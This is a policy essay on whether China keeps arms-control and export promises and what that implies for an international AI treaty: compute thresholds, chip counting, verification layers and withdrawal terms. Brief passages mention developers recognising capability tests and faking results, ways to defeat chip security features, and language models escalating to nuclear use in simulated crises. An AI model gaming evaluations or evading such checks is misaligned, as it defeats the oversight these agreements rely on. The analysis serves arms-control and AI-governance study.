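Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use as a painkiller. It also became the leading cause of American overdose deaths. Chinese chemists used to sell it to Americans by mail, and when Beijing banned one version, they altered the molecule slightly and sold a version that was still legal. At a dinner with Donald Trump in December 2018, Xi promised to control fentanyl, and the two leaders agreed to a truce in their trade war. From May 2019, China banned the whole class of related drugs, including versions that nobody had yet made.

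After the 2019 ban, seizures of finished fentanyl arriving directly from China fell sharply. But Chinese companies began selling the ingredients to Mexican criminal groups, which made the drug themselves. Many of those ingredients also have legal uses, and the ban didn't cover most of them. As with missiles and Pakistan, China kept its promise about the finished product, while the trade shifted to what was needed to make it.

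In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending several kinds of contact with the United States, including joint work against narcotics. The 2019 ban stayed in force, but American investigators lost most of the help they had been getting with Chinese suspects.

Xi agreed to resume cooperation on fentanyl when he met Joe Biden in California in November 2023. In September 2024 China placed controls on three fentanyl ingredients, more than two years after a United Nations commission voted to restrict them. Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl in February 2025 and doubled it in March. That October he and Xi made a deal that halved the tariff, and in November China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

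Outsiders can check these promises more easily than most other promises. Anyone can read the Chinese drug schedules, customs officers count what they seize, and laboratories can sometimes work out which ingredients went into a batch. It is much harder to tell how seriously Chinese police pursue the sellers. American overdose deaths fell steeply in 2024, but wider use of overdose-reversing medicine and changes in drug use may explain much of the decline.

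### Two readings of China's behaviour

On a sceptical reading, China makes narrow promises when it wants something and keeps them while the pressure or reward lasts. The timing of the promises fits this well. The letter on Iran came on the eve of one summit. China issued its missile export law shortly before another summit, and its rules on biological exports eleven days before that second one. The cyber agreement followed a threat of sanctions, and the chemical restrictions of 2025 came with a tariff cut.

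On the other reading, China came to see the spread of weapons as a danger to itself. Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* traces Chinese nonproliferation policy from 1980 to 2004. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, he argues that China went from criticising the international nonproliferation system to supporting it with some reservations, and that American diplomacy had a large and lasting part in this. One chapter covers the growth of a community of arms-control specialists in China. Such specialists can keep a policy going after the original bargain has lapsed, because working on it has become their job.

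Medeiros can therefore accept that pressure mattered. Pressure may have produced the first promises, and the accompanying laws and officials may have given China a lasting interest in keeping them. The two readings differ over whether China would keep its promises once the pressure was gone.

Some of the later evidence favours him. The later record contains nothing comparable to giving another country a bomb design, and China has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2003 it reportedly seized a North Korea-bound trainload of a chemical used in making nuclear weapons, and from 2006 it voted for several rounds of United Nations sanctions on North Korea and Iran. China kept its export law even though the missile-control group did not admit it after it applied in 2004.

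But his book ends in 2004, when events favored his thesis. That year China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to sell reactors to countries that keep some nuclear sites closed to inspectors. Because China had signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan shortly before joining, that reactor was exempt from the rule. China later agreed to build two more and said that an earlier agreement covered those too. It went ahead with them even though American officials called them inconsistent with its obligations.

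North Korea is a worse example. In August 2011 a Chinese company shipped it four very large vehicles, which the shipping papers described as off-road trucks. The following April, vehicles that appeared to be the same model carried long-range missiles through Pyongyang. The manufacturer belonged to China's state aerospace industry, but an unnamed White House official attributed the sale to poor enforcement of sanctions, not deliberate proliferation, and the Obama administration imposed no penalty. A civilian buyer may have deceived the company, but China controlled the border and had voted for the sanctions.

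China's record is easier to explain if one separates what the state does itself from what it stops others doing. Beijing seems to have lost interest in spreading nuclear weapons, probably because a nuclear North Korea and a frightened Japan are bad for China. Policing thousands of exporters is expensive and mostly benefits other countries, so Beijing does more of it when Washington is watching or offering something in return. The director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency testified in 2004 that Chinese firms sometimes acted without their government's knowledge. This is plausible for a small trader but much less so for NORINCO. Pakistan is a separate matter because China wants it strong enough to balance India, and no American reward has outweighed that interest.

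An AI agreement would contain promises about the state's own conduct, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and promises to control companies, such as stopping them from releasing dangerous models. The second kind would need the steady enforcement that China's exporters often escaped.

### China's complaint

Chinese officials describe much of this history as broken American promises. In 1982 the United States said it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. In September 1992 it announced the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to the island, and the M-11 missiles reportedly reached Pakistan two months later. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Washington treated the two sales as unrelated, since one was legal under American law and the other broke a Chinese commitment. Beijing saw them as comparable, because in each case the seller had said it would limit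 weapons sales to a rival's neighbour.

The complaint about linkage also has some basis. The 1985 agreement on reactor sales contained nothing about a letter on Iran, yet China waited more than 12 years for the agreement to take effect. In 2020 the United States put a Chinese police forensic institute on a trade blacklist over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China said this damaged cooperation on fentanyl, since the institute was connected with its national drug laboratory. The United States removed the institute from the list in November 2023, when Xi agreed to resume cooperation.

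China can also point to rules that changed. The United States helped India win an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules in 2008, then objected when China wanted similar freedom in Pakistan. It had also encouraged China to sign the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the Senate then voted down. In 2001 Medeiros called American missile defence the central security dispute between the two countries, and the United States left the ABM Treaty the following year. His later book has a chapter on the "negative feedback" of missile defence on Chinese arms-control policy. According to the South China Morning Post, a Chinese official magazine complained after the *Yinhe* affair that the false accusation was not an isolated incident and reflected the mindset of "some Americans".

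These grievances explain why Beijing wants concessions before it acts, but they do not excuse all of its conduct. Washington lifted the 1991 sanctions as agreed, and the missiles still went to Pakistan. China also links unrelated issues when it suits Beijing, as in 2022, when it suspended counternarcotics cooperation with the United States over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Washington, for its part, was often too lenient, waiving the penalty for a broken promise in return for a new one. Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that the next violation would bring little punishment, and Chinese diplomats could conclude that they could win concessions for the same promise more than once.

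## Why China has refused limits on its nuclear forces

China made promises about what its companies sold abroad, but it has made no comparable promise about the number of its own nuclear weapons. Since 2019 it has rejected Donald Trump's proposal for three-way talks with the United States and Russia. Yet when Trump and Vladimir Putin came to Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told them that nuclear weapons should be completely banned and destroyed. Jiang Zemin had used almost the same words in 1999, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). China can call for abolition while refusing limits because it wants other countries to act first.

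### What China wants first

China's fullest recent statement of its position is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It proposes that the countries with the largest arsenals first make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts, and that the other nuclear states join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The paper gives no number of warheads at which this would happen, so Beijing can decide for itself when to join.

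China also wants countries to make promises about when they would use nuclear weapons before it discusses how many they can have. Under a no-first-use pledge, a country promises not to use nuclear weapons unless it is attacked with them first. In January 1994 China sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no-first-use, and it repeated the proposal in July 2024. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that critics call the idea unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. Inspectors cannot verify a country's intentions. The pledge would also be a bigger concession for the United States than for China, because some American allies rely on the possibility of a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

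China's third objection is to transparency, which it says should be voluntary and should concern intentions more than weapons. Secrecy protects a small force, because an enemy that knew where several hundred warheads were might hope to destroy most of them in a first strike and shoot down the rest. A country with thousands of warheads has less to fear from disclosure. This is an acute case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. The vulnerability of a small force also helps explain why the white paper objects so strongly to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield.

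China does accept some inspections and give some notice of missile launches, neither of which would help an enemy find its warheads. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member according to the white paper, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. It has an agreement with Russia on giving notice of missile launches, and it voluntarily warned the United States before test launches into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

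### From the 1963 test ban to the 1996 one

China refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which came a year before the first Chinese nuclear test. The three governments that wrote the treaty had already tested hundreds of weapons and could continue testing underground. Signing would have meant China giving up the simplest way to test a first bomb. The white paper still justifies the Chinese bomb as a way to "break the existing nuclear monopoly".

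China found the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1992, much easier to accept. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. China kept all its weapons and took on only a loose duty to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which China signed in September 1996, demanded more because it bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. China had carried out 45 known tests since 1964, far fewer than the United States, and it signed even though a ban preserved the American lead in test data. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which cannot take effect until they and seven other states do, but China says it has observed a moratorium on testing.

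### One round of talks

On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, met his American counterpart, Mallory Stewart, in Washington for the first such talks in nearly five years. The Americans wanted to know more about China's nuclear plans and learned little. Stewart later admitted there had been little "substantive progress" but thought it unrealistic to expect more from a first meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. Nine days after the talks, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that their officials would continue them.

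There was no second round of talks. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said China would hold off on one because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages Washington had approved since the first meeting, including $360 million of drones and loitering munitions a month before the suspension. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in letting other disputes block arms control.

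Arms sales are unlikely to fully explain why China suspended the talks. In August 2023, the Biden administration offered Taiwan military financing usually reserved for sovereign states, and China still came to Washington for talks that November. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) points to Lin's wider complaint about the political atmosphere, which Kulacki connects to American tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. He also describes an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. The Chinese team included Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, and one long-standing Chinese participant said he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks reports of this meeting probably influenced the decision to suspend the official talks, but he offers no direct evidence from inside the Chinese government.

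Despite the suspension, Biden and Xi affirmed four months later that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not limit either country's arsenal.

### How many warheads China has

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that China had about 600 warheads, with more in production. SIPRI put the figure at 620 in January. By the Pentagon's estimates, the stockpile roughly tripled in four years, from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to a little over 600 through 2024. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* compares the independent estimates.

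| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | About 620 | About 3,700 | About 4,400 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | About 34 | About 1,800 | About 1,800 |

The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but it also wrote in its latest report that production slowed in 2024. SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, and it would have to add between 75 and 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that China would catch up "within 10 years" (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). That looks too fast for warheads, since American projections give China as many as 1,500 by 2035, about 40% of the present American stockpile.

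According to SIPRI figures in The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one*, China already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though many of the silos are still empty. In the white paper, China insists that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but it says little about why that minimum has risen so quickly.

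### The end of New START

New START was failing well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 removed the last binding caps on the two largest arsenals, which made it harder to ask China to accept a cap of its own. But the growth of China's arsenal had also made the treaty harder to renew. A former American assistant secretary of state argues in Just Security's *The Future of Arms Control* that Washington cannot accept limits that bind only itself and Moscow while China has none.

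Trump proposed an "improved" treaty that would include China. Lin replied that it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament talks "at this stage", which leaves room for China to change its position later.

At Shenzhen the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), gives the subject two sentences and mentions no limits. This was still more than many observers had expected from Beijing. Trump then said it is hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to offer to give up half (Reuters, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*). China demands that the largest arsenals shrink first, which would require the United States to make cuts that Trump finds hard to offer.

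### The accusation of a secret test

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told diplomats in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He alleged that China had hidden the explosions by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the CTBT.

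China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, a step Trump had announced in October 2025. Li Song, a Chinese ambassador in Vienna, cited the head of the CTBT's monitoring organisation, who had said its network detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test.

The organisation's fuller statement, CTBTO (2026), supports neither government. Its stations recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data cannot show what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a weak signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site. The pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion, but earthquakes can produce it too, and the two are harder to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the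 signal. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

Decoupling is a plausible way to hide a small test. Liang cites a 2012 study by the American National Academies, which found that setting off the explosion in a rock cavity could reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. But the study found that a tester could not be sure how well the cavity would work. Decoupling could explain how the monitors might have missed a test, but it is not evidence that one took place.

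An on-site inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and China and the United States have both delayed that by not ratifying it. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, adds that the time passed since 2020 makes an objective answer even harder to reach.

### Does Washington have anything to bargain with?

Robert Joseph, a former American envoy on nonproliferation, doubts that arms control with China can succeed. At a forum reported by The Washington Times (2025), he said that the United States has lost the bargaining power that led to the INF Treaty and START. He considers the prospects for an agreement even worse with Beijing than with Moscow, because China has flatly said it is not interested. In his view, China is expanding its arsenal to deter the United States from intervening if it invades Taiwan. He favors relying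 on the Golden Dome missile defense system, which he says could convince adversaries that a missile attack would largely fail.

In 1972, Nixon won a concession from Moscow by agreeing to limit missile defence. The United States could use Golden Dome the same way, and the former official writing for Just Security suggests offering limits on space-based interceptors in exchange for Russian and Chinese concessions. He still thinks the United States may need to build up its forces before it can negotiate reductions. But if Washington intends to keep Golden Dome whatever China does, China's obvious response is to build enough missiles to overwhelm it.

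In April 2025, ten months before New START was due to expire, Rose Gottemoeller's Foreign Affairs article *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* called for parallel negotiations with Russia and China. She hoped that Trump's evident horror of nuclear weapons would lead him to seek real restrictions. Separate talks would suit the two countries' different arsenals, since Washington could discuss warhead ceilings with Moscow and launch warnings with Beijing. A dispute over Ukraine would also not have to stop both sets of talks.

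In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that Russia and China are building weapons to overturn the American-led order and will not trade them for stability. He would keep talking to both countries but not negotiate with them. His argument is too broad, since the Soviet Union also wanted to displace American power and still signed the INF Treaty. He is more persuasive about China's present intentions, because Gottemoeller's plan depends on Beijing being a willing partner, which it was not in the 2023 talks.

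Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argued at a March 2026 briefing that China can refuse limits more easily because American aggression towards Venezuela, Iran and Greenland has reduced international pressure on it (*US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*, The Star). Some countries, he said, may even start to welcome China's military growth as a counterweight. In his view, the United States has lost diplomatic leverage as well as the military leverage that concerns Joseph, and an American buildup could make the diplomatic problem worse. Thomas Countryman of the Arms Control Association said at the same briefing that none of the three governments was working seriously towards a negotiation.

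### A limited inference for AI

A government that is behind in AI will probably resist an agreement that freezes the gap, and may negotiate more seriously as it approaches parity. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972, after it had largely caught up. China, which has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, refuses numerical limits. Britain and France have also been reluctant to join wider talks, mainly because their arsenals are smaller, so a government can resist limits without being hostile to the United States.

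An equal limit, unlike a freeze, leaves the weaker side room to grow. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes that China would probably stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it filled every launcher it has. An article published by the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China might therefore accept that limit as a voluntary commitment, though a commitment without verification could be unstable. By the same logic, a country with fewer AI chips would have more reason to accept an equal limit than a ban on buying more.

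Some of the evidence counts against the inference. China signed the 1996 test ban while it was far behind, although this example would be much weaker if the American accusation about 2020 proved true. Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet in 1922 because the United States offered something in return. The Chinese experts at the Shanghai meeting said that their leaders do not seek numerical parity, only the ability to retaliate after an attack. If so, China's willingness to negotiate depends on how safe its forces are, and it would not negotiate just because it had matched American numbers.

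The inference would look wrong if China matched the United States in deployed missiles and still refused any ceiling, or if it accepted a binding freeze on AI while clearly behind. If China suspended talks over Taiwan again, that would be harder to interpret, because the reason could be either the military balance or the Taiwan dispute itself.

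## What an AI agreement could limit and check

Rivals have to choose a limit on something that outsiders can count, measure or test, whether they freeze a gap or accept equal ceilings. The five main candidates for AI are the compute used in training, the chips and data centres that supply it, the abilities a model shows in tests, particular military uses, and the release of a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it).

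Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall into their dead zone, but the table shows that the five candidates differ a good deal on the same two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability now means whether an outsider can tell banned activity from permitted activity, because an AI agreement might restrict civilian work too. The placements are rough, and Vaynman and Volpe did not make them.

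| What the agreement limits | Can outsiders tell banned from permitted? | What else would inspectors see? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Not from outside, but partly with instruments in the data centre | A lot, including models, data and code |
| Chips and data centres | Yes for large sites, no for small ones | Little, if they only count |
| Tested abilities | Only as well as the tests work | A lot, since they must test the model itself |
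| Named military uses | Rarely | Military secrets |
| Release of weights | Yes if the release is public | Almost nothing |

### What inspectors would see and miss

Of the things an agreement could limit, chips are the easiest to count. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies can readily find a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. New chips are easier to follow than old ones because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could track chips from its factories to declared data centres, although China is building its own supply chain. Inspectors would be most likely to miss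 small collections and chips sold before the agreement. They also couldn't tell from a count how the chips are used, since the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

To check a limit on training compute, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to running models. Power use also roughly indicates whether chips are training a model or running one. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), such signs are too coarse to show whether a particular training run broke a rule. For that, inspectors or their instruments need access to code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Even then, a small violation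 could fall within the margin of error.

Limits on tested abilities would be closer to what governments worry about, and Scher and colleagues would prefer them. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and by the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model already exists. Inspectors who tested only public products would miss private ones, and a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the results. Honest tests can mislead too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes one system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days.

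There is good reason to limit military uses of AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulated crises in which language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated suddenly and occasionally resorted to nuclear weapons. But inspectors would have no physical test like the INF Treaty's neutron readings, and the line between permitted and banned uses is unclear. The Pentagon plans to connect its command systems, using AI to organise and analyse information for commanders, and aims to include nuclear command and communications. A government could truthfully promise that a human decides whether to launch, even if AI selects the information that person sees. Many narrow military applications also use too little compute for chip monitoring to detect.

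A ban on publishing weights would need hardly any inspectors, because everyone can see a public release. But watching for public releases would miss a copy that a government gave privately to an ally or that a thief took. A ban also can't recall models that are already public. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models larger than Scher and colleagues would allow anyone to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. An agreement could at most limit how much further training the published models receive.

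### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence (AI substantially better than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would stop all countries from approaching superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its governing council.

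The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans new runs of more than 10^24 operations, a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and further training of existing models beyond 10^23. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin, because they expect better algorithms to make models trained under it more capable over time.

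Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and move them if necessary. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

Before any run that needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would review the code and data, and both would have to consent in writing. They could not take data away, but they could remember what they read. At Votkinsk, by contrast, American inspectors never entered the missile plant. The review would sacrifice a great deal of security for transparency, and it would also let a Chinese official veto an American company's medium-sized project. The draft reduces the security risk at sensitive sites,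 such as military data centres, by giving foreign inspectors less physical access. Russia insisted on a similar exception for its military biological laboratories in 1992, with poor results.

The rule on surprise inspections is weaker than its model, the challenge inspection of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it requires the consensus of the governing council. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself. Other governments might treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors do, but they would still not know what was in the building.

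If sanctions failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The threat might deter a small country, but Washington or Beijing would be unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They outline a slower route in which governments first make a joint declaration and share limited information, then give advance notice of large training runs. Baker found that nuclear inspection also grew stronger in steps.

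### How many chips, for how long

The time needed to reach a limit is

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 uses a fast, low-precision number format and runs at half its maximum speed. That gives about 989 trillion operations a second, or 8.5 × 10^19 a day. Reaching 10^24 operations takes about 11,700 chip-days, which could be many chips running for a short time or a few running for a long time. The first row below contains their figures, and the other rows follow from the same assumptions.

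| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 (approval needed) | Time to reach 10^24 (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The exemption for 16 chips looks reasonable on these numbers, because 16 unregistered chips would take two years to reach the banned level. A company with 10,000 chips could reach it in little more than a day, so inspectors would have to monitor large sites continuously rather than visit monthly.

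These times hold only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Lamberth and Scharre report that the number for image recognition halved every nine months, which is slightly slower, at a factor of about 2.5 a year. Suppose training a model takes 10^24 operations on the day governments sign.

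| Years after signing | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | Time on 16 chips | Operations needed, halving every nine months | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 244 days | 4.0 × 10^23 | 290 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.6 × 10^23 | 115 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 6.3 × 10^22 | 46 days |

After three years, an unregistered group of chips could do in four to seven weeks what used to take two years. To restore the original delay, governments would have to cut the exemption from 16 chips to one at the slower rate, or to less than one at the faster rate, and would then be policing individual machines. Faster chips do not loosen the rule in the same way, because the draft defines the exemption in H100-equivalents, but they make a group of a given power smaller and easier to hide.

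Neither rate is a safe forecast. The slower one comes from image recognition, a different task from training today's language models. Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

Both rates also come from periods when research was unrestricted. The draft restricts research to stop this erosion, so its compute ceiling depends on the research ban, which is the hardest of its bans to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But they concede that a secret project on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

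### Is compute like naval tonnage?

A sceptic could object that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, the measure that made the naval treaties of the 1920s possible. Tonnage worked because outsiders could estimate a ship's size, and size was a fair guide to fighting power.

Compute is a good thing to count because a chip performs a known number of operations a second and a training run uses a definite total. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether to count only a model's initial training or also later training and the compute used to run it. The choice matters more now that some models give better answers when they use more compute on each question. But negotiators could settle this with a definition, as earlier negotiators did when they decided what counted as a ship's displacement.

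Compute works much less well as a guide to power, as the three-year example shows. Tonnage and the launcher counts of SALT I were imperfect too. Designers, for instance, kept improving the ships they could build within a given weight. An agreement can survive some mismatch between what it counts and what its members fear, but with AI the mismatch grows faster. No navy made a battleship 16 times as powerful in three years without making it heavier.

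The objection therefore applies to a permanent threshold but not to one that is regularly revised. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous, and notes that their proponents expect to update them as algorithms improve. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

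This gives an advantage to whichever government wants to keep training. The limit loosens as algorithms improve, and both governments must agree each time to tighten it. Automatic yearly cuts would reverse that advantage, but before signing, negotiators would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve.

### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the RAND Corporation, look for ways to verify almost any rule about large-scale AI, from a training limit to a requirement for safety tests. They divide verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did declared data centres do any undeclared large-scale work? Are there hidden data centres? A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were least able to answer.

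They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Limited versions existed, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needed development, and the strongest versions needed redesigned hardware |
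| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and re-run samples of it | Needed development and mass installation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Already in use |

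Chip security features offer the clearest view of what a chip has done. Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the inspected country owns the chips and may have made them, and such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. If the features proved flawed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

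Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because both governments could examine a simple device before anyone installed it. The readings would go to a small computing centre that neither government fully controlled. The inspecting side would supply and secure the computers, and the inspected side would guard the room, block radio signals and search people as they left. The computers could process a great deal of secret information while releasing little more than a "pass" or "fail". This proposal is the closest to the INF Treaty's neutron detector. Some of the methods it needs do not exist yet, and precise monitoring might require millions of devices.

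Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could resist a competent government. They knew of no significant progress by late 2025. They think that until such mechanisms exist, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on people to reveal violations. Baker and colleagues are encouraged by how many people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 712 for Gemini. But Biopreparat's large staff mostly kept its secret for 17 years. A protected channel for whistleblowers would have helped if Soviet scientists had dared to use it. The three layers that are ready now are also less independent than they look, because a state can weaken all of them at once by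 watching its scientists closely. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be able to reveal a violation.

Even if all six layers worked, they might also miss a training run just above the draft treaty's limit. Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of chips for months. On the assumptions above, 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's ceiling. The layers would be far better suited to a ceiling of 10^26, which 10,000 chips would take about four months to reach, but that ceiling would permit models that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous to build.

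Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme can hold back a given AI ability forever, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. On that view, a limit on AI needs a plan for how it will end. They see verification as a way to prepare defences and understand the newest models before others can build similar ones.

### Leaving the agreement

Finke reviewed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with members who wanted to leave early. An AI agreement would need rules for both, because governments that limit training give up benefits they will want as soon as they can have them safely.

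Finke proposes a five-year agreement in which members accept a compute limit at once and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Postponing the decision on conditions is sensible because nobody can yet define adequate safety, but a fixed end date gives companies a reason to prepare to race once the limit expires. The limit would also become much less effective over the five years, because the two rates of progress used above would reduce the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about 100 or 240.

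A member could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to train a model at the limit and start building a data centre for them. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty worked relatively well.

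The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to leave. During that year, a departing country would have to give up or disable its registered chips and chip-making equipment, and afterwards it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would prevent breakout only if the departing country complied with them. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Terms this strict might also keep governments from joining, and Finke warns that members with too little freedom to leave become more likely to cheat.

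Finke's four-month notice period has the opposite weakness. It is based on how long an outsider needs to build a data centre, but the United States and China already have data centres. If either gave notice, the other would have four months to prepare, and the country that left could begin a banned training run the day after it left.

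## The bargaining strength of the United States and China in AI

Whether Washington or Beijing would sign an AI agreement, and on whose terms, depends partly on what each can withhold from the other. The United States has the best models and, together with its allies, controls the best chips and the machines that make them. China dominates the supply of some essential minerals and gives away models that are nearly as good as America's. It also has a huge market and plenty of electricity.

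### How far behind China is

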